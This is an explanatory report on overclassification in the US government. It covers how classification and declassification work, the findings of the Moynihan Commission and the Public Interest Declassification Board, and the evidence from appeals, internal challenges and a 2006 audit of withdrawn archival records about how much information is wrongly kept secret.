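# Overclassification and the Tendency of Government Secrecy to Expand

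## How US classification works and what counts as overclassification

Overclassification means classifying information when national security does not require it. US officials classify information when they formally decide that its disclosure could damage national security. Only people who hold a security clearance and need the information for their work may then see it. Even harsh critics accept that some information should be classified. In *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in September 2026, Lauren Harper grants that the system exists to protect legitimate secrets but calls its overuse one of the worst and least addressed failures of modern government.

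The complaint raises the broader question of whether secrecy adopted for a good reason spreads to information that the reason does not cover. A government may have excellent reasons to hide how a weapon works but poor reasons to hide that the weapon is unsafe, or that the government's own experts advised against buying it. Similarly, there are obvious reasons to guard an AI model's weights (the learned numbers that let anyone who copies them run the model), but those reasons do not automatically justify hiding what the developer knows about the model's dangers.

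The president, not Congress, sets most of the rules. Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13526 Classified National Security Information* (2009) replaced a line of earlier orders going back to 1940. It was still in force in September 2025, when the Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees classification across the government, issued guidance under it in *ISOO Notice 2025-01* (2025).

The order has three classification levels. Information is Confidential if its unauthorized disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause damage" to national security, Secret if the expected damage is serious, and Top Secret if it is exceptionally grave. "National security" here means national defense or foreign relations. The order doesn't explain how to distinguish damage from serious damage, or serious damage from exceptionally grave damage. Richard Nixon's 1972 order gave examples for the upper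 two levels, such as armed hostilities against the United States for Top Secret, but none for Confidential.

Expected damage is not enough by itself. The government must own, produce or control the information, an authorized official must make the decision, and the information must fall into one of eight categories:

- military plans, weapons and operations
- information from foreign governments
- intelligence activities, sources and methods, and codes
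- foreign relations
- scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security
- programs for safeguarding nuclear materials
- vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure
- weapons of mass destruction

These are wide enough that the argument is usually about damage. *Information-Disclosure Risks and Benefits*, a handbook chapter written under an earlier order, treats damage as the hardest requirement to establish. An official in significant doubt about whether to classify information must leave it unclassified, and one in significant doubt about the level must choose the lower one, but nobody can go to court to enforce this.

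The order also forbids officials to classify information in order to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, prevent embarrassment, restrain competition, or delay the release of information that doesn't need protection. This rule depends on the official's purpose, so an official who classifies an embarrassing report because it contains a real military secret has not broken it, even though doing so also prevents embarrassment.

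### One fact from classification to release

Suppose the Air Force buys a coastal radar, and tests in 2026 show that it cannot detect aircraft flying below 150 metres. An official with original classification authority, the delegated power to classify information for the first time, reviews this limit. The government owns the information, it concerns a system's vulnerability, and the official can describe the damage from disclosure, since an attacker who knew of the gap would fly through it. The official classifies the limit as Secret.

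The official must also say when the secrecy ends. The Air Force plans to replace the radar in 2034, so the official picks that year. If there is no obvious earlier date, the default is ten years, which the official can extend to 25 if the information will stay sensitive that long. The test report carries the classification level, the official's identity, the office, the reason and the end date. Each portion also has its own marking, so a reader can tell the one secret paragraph from the forty unclassified ones.

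The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) counts only 1,661 people with this power, in 19 agencies. The office's inspectors thought many of them did not need it. At one agency, several had not used it in over a decade.

The decision next goes into a classification guide, the agency's written instructions on which facts are secret, at what level and for how long. The entry might read "minimum detection height: Secret, system vulnerability, declassify 2034". A less careful drafter might write "radar performance: Secret", which would also classify the range figures in the manufacturer's brochure. The difference is easy to overlook, but it affects many later decisions. Of nine guides that the Information Security Oversight Office examined in fiscal 2024, three gave no specific reasons for classifying or left too much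 of the decision to the user.

From here on, nobody needs original classification authority to mark a document that repeats the fact. Suppose an engineer with a clearance writes a budget request for a second radar and explains why the first is inadequate. The sentence about the gap repeats classified information, so the engineer marks it Secret. This is derivative classification, which means marking a new document as classified because it repeats or draws on information that is already classified. The whole request becomes a Secret document, though the engineer should move the sensitive sentence into a separate annex if that is practicable. A colleague then prepares a briefing that combines the radar gap with a fact about a satellite that is classified until 2049. Under the order, the briefing takes the later of the two declassification dates.

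Almost all classification is derivative. Agencies made 39,240 original decisions in fiscal 2016 and 55,206,368 derivative ones, roughly 1,400 to one (Price 2017, *National Archives*). The derivative count is imprecise. When inspectors visited one agency in fiscal 2024 that had reported creating hundreds of classified documents, they found mostly email replies and forwards. Still, no plausible correction would change the overall pattern, in which a small group makes rules that a very large group applies.

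In 2034 the radar gap becomes unclassified in the original test report, but the briefing keeps its marking for another fifteen years unless somebody reviews it. To get an earlier review, a cleared reader can challenge the marking, or a member of the public can request a review of a specific document. If the agency refuses the public request, the requester can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), which can overrule the agency. Records of permanent historical value are declassified automatically at the end of their twenty-fifth year, though agencies can exempt some information for longer, under headings such as human sources, codes and weapons of mass destruction. Leaked information stays classified, so the 150-metre figure would remain classified even if a flying magazine printed it in 2028.

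### Secrecy outside the executive order

One large body of secrets follows different rules, which Congress set in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Act defines Restricted Data as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (the material that can fuel a bomb or a reactor), or the use of that material to produce energy. Such data is called "born secret" because it is classified from the moment it exists, wherever it originates, without anyone having to decide that it is dangerous. It stays secret unless officials act to release it. *Two Steps Forward, One Step Back* (David 2007) explains that these records are also exempt from the automatic declassification that applies to other classified records, so the public can obtain them only by requesting them.

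The CIA's *Secrecy vs. Disclosure* (1976), an internal study of the classification system, judged Restricted Data perhaps the most successful security program in the government, even though such a broad definition seems to invite overclassification. One reason was that the Act also requires officials to declassify whatever they can publish without undue risk, and the study said the nuclear agency complied strictly.

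Agencies can also hold back unclassified information. The White House's *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2010) created a common system for material that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect, such as personal records, companies' proprietary data and law enforcement files. Agencies don't have to show damage to national security before applying the label. The label governs only how a document is handled, so an agency needs a separate legal ground to refuse a public request for it.

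The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), under which anyone may request federal records, provides nine such grounds, three of which matter most here. Exemption 1 covers information properly classified under an executive order. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute shields, including Restricted Data and the "sources and methods" protected by the CIA's founding law. The CIA's general counsel told the Senate in 1974 that the agency could withhold sources-and-methods material even when it did not qualify for classification. Exemption 5 covers internal deliberations, such as drafts, advice and arguments among staff. So in 2034, with the radar gap unclassified, the Air Force might still refuse to release the memo in which its engineers had recommended a different radar. A requester can sue, and the agency then has to justify the refusal to a judge, who may read the document in private.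 The CIA study notes that in most of the early sources-and-methods cases, judges accepted the agency's sworn statements without reading the documents.

### Four meanings of overclassification

People use the word for at least four faults, and the remedies differ.

Some information is classified even though it doesn't meet the legal standard for any level. The CIA study gives several examples. Staff recorded their hours on forms pre-printed with "Secret When Filled In", so even the time cards of people who worked openly for the agency were Secret. The 1975 memorandum that set up a group to study classification was marked Confidential, and the study found no acceptable reason for this. As early as 1907, the Army's Chief of Artillery complained about Confidential papers, one of which contained a formula for whitewash.

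In other cases the information deserves protection but is classified at too high a level. A directive on intercepted communications was classified Top Secret, though one of the agency's own specialists thought it should be Secret at most. The study mostly reserves the word "overclassification" for this fault and calls the whitewash kind "unnecessary classification". The distinction is useful because lowering a document's level to the correct one lets more cleared officials read it but still doesn't open it to the public.

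Secrecy can also last too long. The 2027 briefing is one example, since it still keeps a radar's blind spot secret after the radar is scrapped in 2034. The CIA study may be another. Its opening pages list the date of automatic declassification as impossible to determine, and it is stamped as approved for release in December 2012, 36 years after it was written. The study itself criticizes the way secretaries typed the code exempting a document from automatic declassification onto nearly every classified page.

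The last fault is that information can meet the standard, at the right level and for the right time, even though disclosing it would do more good than harm. Suppose the coastal radar also serves the civilian controllers who guide small planes. Publishing the gap would help an attacker, so Secret is the correct level. But it would also warn pilots that nobody on the ground can see them below 150 metres, and over some years that warning might well save more lives than the secrecy does. The official who classified the number did not have to consider this, because none of the conditions for classification concerns the benefits of disclosure. The White House order lets a senior official weigh the public interest when deciding whether to declassify, but only in "exceptional cases", at that official's discretion, and again with no right of appeal to a court.

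Congress did not settle which of these it meant when it passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010, partly in response to the finding that agencies had failed to share intelligence before the attacks of September 11, 2001. *Secrecy vs. Disclosure*, a 2013 post on Unredacted, the blog of a group called the National Security Archive that obtains and publishes government records, objected that the Act never defined overclassification. It therefore missed what the post considered the larger problem, that too many documents technically meet the standard for classification but still should not be secret. An agency could retrain its staff, correct every marking, and report success without changing the radar gap.

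The post goes further than its evidence when it cites the 1976 study as proof that this flaw is old. The CIA author found that the root cause was people failing to apply the definitions strictly, which supports the three simpler meanings instead. The study does concede that the criteria are vague, and quotes a law professor, Stanley Futterman, who said the whole system rests on "subjective decisions about contingent political effect". If he is right, whether information fails the standard or barely meets it depends partly on who is classifying it.

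There is a case for keeping disputes about public benefit out of the definition of overclassification. A classifier can be trained to recognize damage from disclosure, and an inspector can check the result. But whether pilots' safety outweighs an attacker's advantage is a policy judgment on which careful people may differ, and calling the losing view an "error" makes the disagreement look like sloppiness. The drawback of excluding these disputes is that an inspector who checks documents only against the order will find all the disputed ones properly classified, however much the public would gain from reading them.

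### Overclassification and expansion

All four faults concern particular items of information, while expansion is a change in the kinds of information an agency keeps secret. For example, an agency might start by classifying a weapon's design and later also classify studies of its risks, the debate over whether to build it, and records of its failures.

Overclassification can happen without secrecy expanding. If the Air Force keeps a radar's blind spot Secret for thirty years after scrapping the radar, it overclassifies that information the whole time, but the amount of secret information does not grow.

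Secrecy can expand without overclassification, at least by the legal standard. An official classifies the maintenance schedule because it shows which stations have no second radar, which would help an attacker. The accident report on a plane the radar missed and the auditors' critique of the purchase are classified too, because a reader could work out the gap from either one. Officials may even classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something damaging. Officials can apply the damage test honestly each time and still expand what is kept from the public, from a height in metres to whether the Air Force bought a bad radar.

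The CIA study describes something close to this as the "layered secret," a legitimate secret surrounded by successive layers of secrecy. It does not condemn the practice, and presents satellite reconnaissance as showing both its good and bad sides. It recommends continuing to check that the core secret is still secret and that the layers around it are still necessary.

An inspector can compare a sample of this year's files with the classification guide and count the wrong markings. To find out whether secrecy has expanded, someone has to compare the subjects an agency withheld when the secrecy began with those it withholds now, including unclassified information it withholds under Exemption 5 or another label.

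## What the Moynihan Commission and the Public Interest Declassification Board found

Official panels have complained since the 1950s that the US government classifies too much. The Defense Department's Committee on Classified Information (1956), led by former assistant secretary of defense Charles Coolidge, found that overclassification had reached "serious proportions". A year later the Wright Commission, created by Congress to examine government security, described papers that officials could have marked Confidential "only by the widest stretch of the imagination", a line Goitein (2023) quoted in Senate testimony. A Defense Science Board task force (1970), led by the physicist Frederick Seitz, called for "major surgery" on the Pentagon's system. In 1985 a Pentagon commission led by retired general Richard Stilwell concluded that "too much information appears to be classified", though it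 had no verifiable figures for how much classified material the department produced, as Harold Relyea told Congress in *Managing Secrecy* (1998).

Their agreement would be stronger evidence if they had worked independently. The Moynihan Commission of 1997 summarized six earlier inquiries in an appendix, *Major Reviews of the U.S. Secrecy System*, and the Public Interest Declassification Board (PIDB) put a passage from the Moynihan Commission at the front of its 2012 report. People who first read that officials classify too much will probably look for examples, and in a large bureaucracy they will find some. Coolidge's committee reached its conclusion after talking to about fifty people, including officials and journalists.

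Still, several of these panels had other purposes. Coolidge's committee was told to find ways to stop leaks, the Wright Commission wanted Congress to make it a crime for newspapers to disclose secrets, and Stilwell's panel was looking for weak points in security. A complaint about too much secrecy carries more weight from people whose job is to protect secrets than from a historian who wants the files. But the panels disagreed about the cause. Coolidge's committee thought the rules were sound and found no case of officials using classification to hide mistakes. Stilwell's panel also blamed poor implementation, whereas Seitz's wanted to overhaul the classification guides and end most secrecy about technical information after five years.

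### The Moynihan Commission's inquiry

In 1994 Congress created the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, usually called the Moynihan Commission after its chairman, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan of New York. When it sent its report to President Clinton, the Moynihan Commission (1997) noted that only one earlier investigation of government secrecy had a basis in statute. Congress gave the members two years to review security clearances and find ways "to reduce the volume of information classified and thereby to strengthen the protection" of legitimate secrets. These instructions already contained the commission's best-known conclusion, that the government would keep its secrets better if it had fewer of them.

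The president appointed four of the twelve members, and the Democratic and Republican leaders of each house of Congress appointed two apiece. The members elected Moynihan, a Democrat, as chairman and Larry Combest, a Republican congressman from Texas, as vice chairman. The others included the conservative senator Jesse Helms, the CIA director John Deutch, a former head of the agency that runs US spy satellites, and a missile-defense manager from Lockheed Martin. The commission was not made up of transparency campaigners, yet it approved all sixteen of its recommendations unanimously. Combest (1997), in *Statement by Vice Chairman Larry Combest*, credited Moynihan's willingness to include everyone's views, which left each member confident that the final list contained his or her points. The unanimity was therefore probably due to bargaining as well as conviction.

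The Moynihan Commission met thirteen times, heard officials, outside experts and defense contractors, and held a roundtable on public access at the National Archives. Its staff visited agencies, read classified documents and sent a questionnaire to 47 departments and agencies, 44 of which replied. The replies are some of the firmest evidence in *Rethinking Classification*, the report's chapter on how officials classify. They showed that there were at least 52 different markings for sensitive but unclassified information, and that people sometimes mistook these markings for a fourth level of classification. Some officials admitted to classifying information improperly because they did not trust other agencies to protect it otherwise.

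The official statistics mostly showed secrecy shrinking. Fewer than 5,400 people had original classification authority in 1995, compared with almost 60,000 in the early 1970s. The Pentagon had cut its special access programs, which restrict access further for especially sensitive projects, from 200 to about 150. Agencies reported more than 3.5 million classification actions in 1995, the lowest number since the count began in 1979. The commission considered that figure extremely rough. Agencies had extrapolated it from samples, and a single action could cover a one-page memorandum or a document of several hundred pages.

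The commission based its finding that officials classified more than national security required on testimony and examples. One intelligence agency had classified a memo about a "family day" for employees' relatives as Confidential because the person who signed it was under cover. The memo would have been unclassified without the name. Another agency classified the entire agenda of a meeting with the commission because of one word. When commission staff asked why certain briefing slides were classified, they got answers such as "This is just the way we prepare our materials."

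These are good examples of bad classification, but they weren't chosen at random, so they can't show how common the problem was. The estimates the commission collected ranged from under 2 percent of classified documents to about 90 percent, and it doubted that anyone could do much better. Thomas Blanton, who directs the National Security Archive and had testified to the commission, later told a House committee that the commission gave far more credence to the highest estimate (*Testimony of Thomas Blanton*, 2016). But the chapter presents the estimates side by side, and the commission declined to choose among them.

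The commission found that officials often classified whatever fitted one of the executive order's categories without considering whether disclosure would cause damage. It partly blamed Ronald Reagan's 1982 order, which had told officials for more than a decade that such information "shall be classified". Bill Clinton's 1995 order changed "shall" to "may".

Two of the commission's findings concern the expansion of secrecy. Officials protecting certain weapons systems had also classified logistics and administrative support for those systems, even where disclosure was unlikely to do any damage. And intelligence agencies had stretched "sources and methods", a phrase that neither the 1947 statute nor any executive order defines, to cover information with only an indirect link to a source. They sometimes applied it to books, newspapers and public broadcasts, on the theory that an adversary could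 learn how analysts think from what the analysts read. The commission added in its *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* that officials too often used classification to keep the public from understanding how they made policy. It did not name the weapons or count the files, so its findings give good reason to think secrecy spread in this way but don't show how often.

Nobody outside the agencies was in a good position to check their classification decisions. The Information Security Oversight Office conducted no on-site reviews of agencies' classified documents between 1994 and late 1996. It had only once sent an agency a formal report on abuse of classification, and it had no authority over Restricted Data, the nuclear information that made up most of what the Energy Department classified.

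### Whether fewer secrets are safer secrets

The commission wrote, "Secrets can be protected more effectively if secrecy is reduced overall." One reason is that every classified document needs secure storage, cleared readers and eventually a reviewer, so money spent protecting a family-day memo cannot be spent protecting an agent's identity. The other is that people who see classification stamps on trivial papers stop taking the stamps seriously. Coolidge's committee had already noticed "a casual attitude toward classified information" at the Pentagon in 1956.

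Both arguments are plausible, but they rest on reasoning and on officials' impressions. The commission did not compare leaks at agencies that classified more and less, or before and after a cut in classification. Some evidence also counts against the claim, at least for deliberate leaks. Coolidge's committee suspected that high-ranking officers and civilians leaked to help their own service against the others, and the Moynihan Commission described leaking as a routine weapon in policy disputes. Someone who leaks to win an argument will pick a useful secret however many secrets the government has. The claim looks stronger for carelessness. It may also be stronger for espionage, because the commission thought the main threat came from people who already held clearances, and fewer secrets might mean fewer such people.

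Combest signed the report but added a foreword with reservations. In *Protecting National Security Secrets in a "Culture of Openness"*, Combest agreed that the government classified too much and kept it secret too long, but held that if the system had to lean one way, "it should err on the side of secrecy." Combest worried in particular about releasing old files in bulk, because a foreign intelligence service could sift through thousands of documents that each seemed harmless to a reviewer and work out what US intelligence cares about and how it operates. Combest preferred to start with documents of historical or policy importance, partly because reviewing everything would take trained people away from intelligence work. This is a serious objection to fast declassification, but a weaker one to the commission's main advice, which was to classify less in the first place.

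### A secrecy law that Congress did not pass

The commission blamed much of the problem on the lack of a law governing classification. It wrote that, outside nuclear energy, secrets were "whatever anyone with a stamp decides to stamp secret". Moynihan regarded secrecy as a form of regulation whose extent the public cannot see, and the proposed statute would have set rules for the officials who impose it.

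Under the draft, officials could classify information only if they had a "demonstrable need" to protect it. When setting standards for classification, the government would have to weigh the benefit of disclosure against the need for secrecy. Classification would lapse after ten years unless the agency recertified the particular information based on a current risk assessment. After thirty years the government would have to release it unless somebody showed that release would harm an individual or an ongoing government activity. The president would still choose the categories of secrets, but would have to publish the procedures and take public comments on them.

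This would have required the rules for classifying the coastal radar's blind spot to take account of the pilots a warning might save. The 2027 briefing, classified until 2049, would also have needed recertification by 2037.

The draft also provided for a National Declassification Center to coordinate the government's review of more than 1.5 billion pages that were over 25 years old and still classified. The center would not be able to overrule an agency that wanted to keep something secret. Blanton suspected that this limit was a concession to Deutch, which would fit Combest's account of how the members reached agreement.

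Moynihan and Helms introduced the Government Secrecy Act in the Senate on May 7, 1997, and Combest and Representative Lee Hamilton, another commissioner, introduced an identical bill in the House. Relyea set out the main objections. Some might argue that the president's powers as commander in chief include control of secrets, so the bill would intrude on presidential authority. Supporters could reply that Congress had already legislated on atomic information and intelligence sources without a constitutional challenge. Another difficulty was that the bill defined national security as "the national defense or foreign relations of the United States", which is about as broad as the wording it was meant to tighten.

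In March 1998 the Senate's majority and minority leaders both became cosponsors of the bill. In June the Committee on Governmental Affairs approved a rewritten version that would have allowed classification only when the expected harm outweighed the public interest in disclosure, and that listed criteria for judging each. This made the bill's central test more demanding, although Combest had feared that Congress would dilute any secrecy law until it achieved nothing. The new version would also have created a review board and let agencies appeal to the president, but it barred courts from reviewing classification decisions. The bill was awaiting a vote by the full Senate in July 1998, and Congress never passed it.

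Blanton was still asking for such a law in 2016 and told the House committee that most of the commission's recommendations had never been carried out. The National Declassification Center did open more than a decade after the report, but it had little power over the agencies. The CIA director never issued the directive the commission had wanted on the proper limits of "sources and methods".

### The PIDB's report of 2012

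Congress created the PIDB in 2000. It has nine members, five chosen by the president and four by congressional leaders, and it can only advise. In 2009 President Obama asked it to design "a more fundamental transformation" of the classification system. The members, led by the former diplomat Nancy Soderberg, consulted officials, historians, technologists and open-government groups. They also put their proposals on a public blog, which received 104 comments in thirteen weeks.

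Most of the conclusions in the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Transforming the Security Classification System* (2012) come from those conversations. The Board told Obama that the government kept too many secrets and kept them too long, and called its findings "conclusive". The agencies disliked the recommendations. Soderberg wrote that there was "little recognition among Government practitioners that there is a fundamental problem", and took this as a reason for the president to step in. Meetings and blog comments can't show whether the people who handled the documents every day knew something the Board did not or had simply grown used to the system.

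One of the Board's proposals was to replace the three classification levels with two. Top Secret would stay, and a new lower level would cover whatever Secret and Confidential information still needed protection. The Board noted that much of the government already worked this way, with two grades of clearance investigation, two of physical protection and two of classified computer network. Many classifiers could not tell Confidential from Secret and chose the higher level to be safe. The Board said it did not want simply to merge Secret and Confidential, because much Confidential information should not be classified at all, and it thought two levels "may lead to less classification overall".

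The Moynihan Commission had considered the same idea and found no evidence that changing the number of levels would reduce classification. It reported that the first draft of Clinton's 1995 order abolished Confidential, but officials put it back, partly because the military would have had to buy many new safes to store Confidential papers as Secret. Steven Aftergood, who ran a project on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), recalled in FAS's *Advisory Board Urges White House to Lead Secrecy Reform* that the Joint Security Commission had recommended two levels in 1994 and that the government had abandoned the idea as unworkable. The State Department would have had particular trouble, since it made 61 percent of its original classification decisions at the Confidential level.

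The Board also wanted classifiers to decide how much protection information needed instead of estimating the damage from disclosure, which it called "more art than science". Classification guides would name a specific consequence of release and set it against the harm of not sharing the information. Aftergood thought this worth considering but doubted how much would change, because anyone who decides how much protection a fact needs has already formed a view of the damage. The Board could answer that the people writing a guide would make that judgment once, so thousands of derivative classifiers would not have to repeat it. That would make classification more consistent, but if they were too cautious, everyone who used the guide would overclassify in the same way.

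Other recommendations were less contentious. Agencies would mark some operational information as short-term and declassify it automatically once the operation was over. They would also promise not to punish officials who chose a lower classification level or none in good faith. Coolidge's committee had noticed in 1956 that superiors might severely criticize a subordinate for releasing too much but rarely for protecting too much.

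The Board considered its most important recommendation to be a steering committee, led by the White House, with authority to carry out the others. Aftergood agreed and called the other objections quibbles by comparison. Agencies would have to give up some of their discretion over what to classify, and he did not expect them to do that unless a president made them.

### Volume and cost in the report of 2020

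The Board's firmest numbers in 2012 were about the volume of classified records. One intelligence agency was accumulating about a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of them every eighteen months. The Board equated a petabyte with 1.2 trillion pages, but its own rate of 112 million pages per terabyte gives roughly 112 billion. Even that smaller figure is nearly ninety times the 1.27 billion pages the whole government had declassified in seventeen years.

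By May 2020, when the Board published *A Vision for the Digital Age*, its main subject had become the volume of classified records. In FAS's *PIDB Urges Modernization of Classification System*, Aftergood quoted the Board's warning that the influx of classified electronic records could soon become "completely unmanageable". The Board wanted agencies to adopt shared technology for classifying and declassifying records, and the president to put one official, an "Executive Agent", in charge of designing the new system. It also reported "widespread, bipartisan recognition" that the government classified too much, for too long, at an unacceptable cost.

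That recognition shows only what people believe. The growth in records and spending is easier to document, but it does not prove overclassification. The Government Secrecy Act put the cost of the system at more than $5.2 billion in 1996, and Blanton gave a figure of over $16 billion twenty years later. Neither total separates the cost of necessary secrets from that of unnecessary ones. Similarly, a petabyte of records may be mostly satellite images or video, all properly classified.

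Aftergood also had practical objections. The Board had placed its Executive Agent within a committee of agency leaders, which would bring back the slow collective bargaining that a single official was supposed to avoid. It did not say how much money the technology needed or which agency should request it, so he expected nothing to happen. His more basic objection was that the Board had left the criteria for secrecy unchanged. People inside and outside the government disagreed, for example, about whether it should reveal the number of US troops in Afghanistan. A faster computer system would apply whatever rule it was given more efficiently, without resolving that disagreement. Aftergood wanted new criteria and a way to settle such disputes.

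### The Board's work in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the Public Interest Declassification Board made overclassification and the lack of common standards across agencies its priorities for the year. Its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) records eight private working sessions and a public panel in November, at which members argued that overclassification slows the sharing of intelligence about China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The CIA demonstrated tools that speed up parts of its declassification work, and a university-affiliated laboratory described its tests of AI models for the same purpose. A third briefing covered classification guides. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, had combined its guidance into one guide that employees can search online, which ought to make careless derivative decisions a little less likely.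 The Board published no new measurement of how much the government overclassifies.

The Board named specific records that it wanted released, including two sets from the 9/11 Commission. One is a 7,000-word summary of what the President's Daily Brief, the president's daily intelligence digest, had reported about al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden and Afghanistan in the three years before the September 11 attacks. The other is a set of seventeen transcripts of interviews with the president, the vice president, senior security officials and outside experts. The Board objected that both were still classified more than two decades later, against the stated wishes of the 9/11 Commission. It planned its public meeting at the Capitol around these records, but a government shutdown delayed the meeting from October 2025 to January 14, 2026.

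The age of the records and the wishes of the people who compiled them are good reasons for a fresh review, though some lines may still be sensitive, since a Daily Brief can contain material from agents and intercepted messages. But the history of these briefs gives some reason to doubt a blanket refusal. When the National Security Archive sued for two of them from the 1960s, the CIA argued that the brief itself was an intelligence method. According to Blanton, the courts let the agency withhold those two but rejected the claim that all such briefs were exempt. The CIA later released many briefs with passages removed. The Archive already had an uncensored copy of one passage withheld under "sources and methods", and the source was the US mission to the United Nations, quoting foreign officials in New York.

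## How much information is overclassified

Nobody knows what share of classified information should not be classified. The Moynihan Commission heard estimates ranging from under 2 percent to about 90 percent and declined to choose among them. Officials have since offered more estimates, and inspectors have checked several batches of records, but nobody has published a review of a random sample of everything the government classifies.

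### Estimates by officials

Critics most often quote a range of 50 to 90 percent. The lower figure comes from Carol Haave, the Pentagon official for counterintelligence and security, who testified to a House subcommittee in August 2004. When members pressed her for a number, she put overclassification at about half. She was answering on the spot about classification decisions in general and did not base her estimate on a review of documents. Still, her office oversaw the Pentagon's classification rules, so she had some reason to give a lower number.

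Thomas Kean, the former New Jersey governor who chaired the 9/11 Commission, said in 2004 that three-quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been classified. His estimate covers only what the commission read, much of it intelligence about al-Qaeda from before the attacks. Some of that intelligence was out of date by then, and the public had an unusually strong interest in it. He may have counted documents as overclassified even though they met the legal standard for secrecy.

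The 90 percent figure comes from Rodney McDaniel, executive secretary of the National Security Council under Ronald Reagan, who said that only about 10 percent of classification was for the "legitimate protection of secrets". He was estimating officials' motives, and a memo stamped Secret to keep a rival department out of an argument may still contain a real secret. McDaniel also worked at the White House, where papers about policy disputes are probably more common than in a radar maintenance office.

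Averaging these numbers or treating them as the ends of a range makes little sense, since each person was estimating something different. They are good evidence that well-placed insiders thought the problem was large, but finding out how large it is requires reading the documents.

### Decisions overturned on appeal

When people appeal an agency's refusal to declassify documents, the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) reads the documents itself. In fiscal 2017 it decided 50 appeals. It released 58 percent of the documents in full and 35 percent in part, and fully upheld the agency on 7 percent, according to Unredacted's *ISOO’s FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019). The official report for fiscal 2018 gave the number of appeals decided, 37, but not how often the panel overruled the agencies. In fiscal 2024, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO)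 reported, the panel decided 14 appeals covering 33 documents. It released 20 documents in full and 6 in part, and upheld the agency on the other 7, or 21 percent.

The rise from 7 to 21 percent probably means very little. A single appeal, about military intelligence on Iraq during the 1991 Gulf War, accounted for 18 of the 33 documents in 2024, so that case alone could have raised or lowered the rate substantially.

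These reversal rates are high, especially for this panel. Its members come from the State, Defense and Justice Departments, the National Archives, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the White House, and the CIA can add a voting member when its secrets are at issue. Several of these organizations produce many secrets themselves. If they overrule one another this often, agencies are clearly withholding many documents they should release.

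But the reversal rate can't be applied to classified documents in general, because people choose what to appeal. Suppose an agency has 10,000 classified documents, and 500 of them, or 5 percent, are wrongly classified. Researchers ask for 200 old ones whose titles sound harmless, and 80 of these are wrongly classified. The agency releases 40 of the 80 and refuses everything else. The researchers then appeal the 50 refusals that look weakest, including 35 of the 40 that involve wrongly classified documents. If the panel decides every case correctly, it overturns 35 of the 50 refusals, or 70 percent, even though only 5 percent of the agency's classified documents are wrongly classified.

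Suppose that at a second agency 4,000 of 10,000 documents are wrongly classified. Its researchers could easily send the panel the same mix of 50 documents, and the reversal rate would again be 70 percent. Anyone who saw only the panel's figures could not tell the two agencies apart.

The appeals the panel decides are also a small, selected share of all requests. In fiscal 2017, the government received 6,540 requests for this kind of review, and the panel decided 50 appeals.

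A document's age matters too, because the panel considers how dangerous its release would be at the time of the appeal. One of the 2024 decisions released Kennedy Library papers on US involvement in Laos in 1961. The officials who classified them may have been right to do so in 1961, so the decision shows only that the papers stayed secret too long.

About 1,200 appeals were pending at the end of fiscal 2024. At 14 decisions a year, the panel would need more than eighty years to decide them all, although it also closed 44 that year without a ruling. In August 2026, ISOO described new procedures for the panel in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*. If these change which appeals the panel takes first, later reversal rates will not be comparable with earlier ones.

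### Challenges from inside the government

Employees with clearances filed 721 formal challenges to classification markings in fiscal 2017 and won 8 percent of them, or about 58. The Federation of American Scientists called that percentage "small but non-negligible". Agencies reported 49 million derivative classification decisions that year.

In the same year, ISCAP released at least part of 93 percent of the documents it considered, while agencies conceded 8 percent of challenges. Neither figure is an estimate of how much information is overclassified. Challengers usually dispute information in current use, which is more likely to be sensitive than a file from 1961, and the agency that classified it makes the first ruling. Most of the challenges also came from a few agencies, so a handful of persistent employees or one well-run program could account for much of the total.

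Few people challenge classification markings. The Pentagon inspector general's *DoD Evaluation of Over-Classification of National Security Information* (2013) found that a majority of the derivative classifiers questioned said they had received no training on how to do so. Only 37.5 percent of the classification guides examined explained the procedure. A low number of successful challenges is therefore weak evidence that the markings are right.

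### Records withdrawn from the National Archives

The largest check on actual records began in December 2005, when the researcher Matthew Aid complained to the National Archives that historical documents had disappeared from its open shelves. ISOO investigated and found that agencies had been going back through public files since 1999 and had withdrawn at least 25,315 records they believed had been released by mistake.

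The auditors read 1,353 of these. In ISOO's *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006) they judged 64 percent of the sample properly classified, 24 percent clearly improper and 12 percent questionable. The results varied enormously from one group of records to another:

| Agency and records | Withdrawn | Sampled | Proper | Questionable | Improper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 17,702 | 403 | 74% | 18% | 8% |
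| CIA, State Department intelligence files | 3,147 | 427 | 50% | 18% | 32% |
| National Archives, Kennedy records | 816 | 251 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| CIA, "Internet Collection" | 254 | 138 | 78% | 9% | 13% |
| Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), Eisenhower records | 134 | 134 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The headline figure of 24 percent gives too much weight to the small groups because the auditors read every FEMA record but only about one in 44 of the Air Force's, then pooled the results. Weighting each group by the number of records withdrawn gives about 12 percent clearly improper, 17 percent questionable and 71 percent proper. The auditors counted all 134 FEMA records as improper, though some might have met the standard for secrecy, because FEMA had declassified its information in them and then classified it again in 2002, when the rules forbade that.

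The auditors were generous, however, about what counted as proper. A record passed if any of the information in it met the standard. Many of the CIA's records passed only because a CIA official's name appeared in the list of recipients. In some of these cases, someone had handwritten the name in the margin of an unclassified document, which the CIA classified about fifty years later.

When the CIA reviewed the first batch of records it had withdrawn from the State Department files, it proposed to keep less than 1 percent entirely secret and 68 percent partly secret, and to release the other 32 percent. It then withheld all of them, along with a similar number of unclassified records, so that nobody could tell from the gaps which ones were sensitive. The CIA's alternative was to close the whole collection of 55 boxes. Its approach had an understandable security purpose, but it meant hiding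 papers that the agency knew were harmless.

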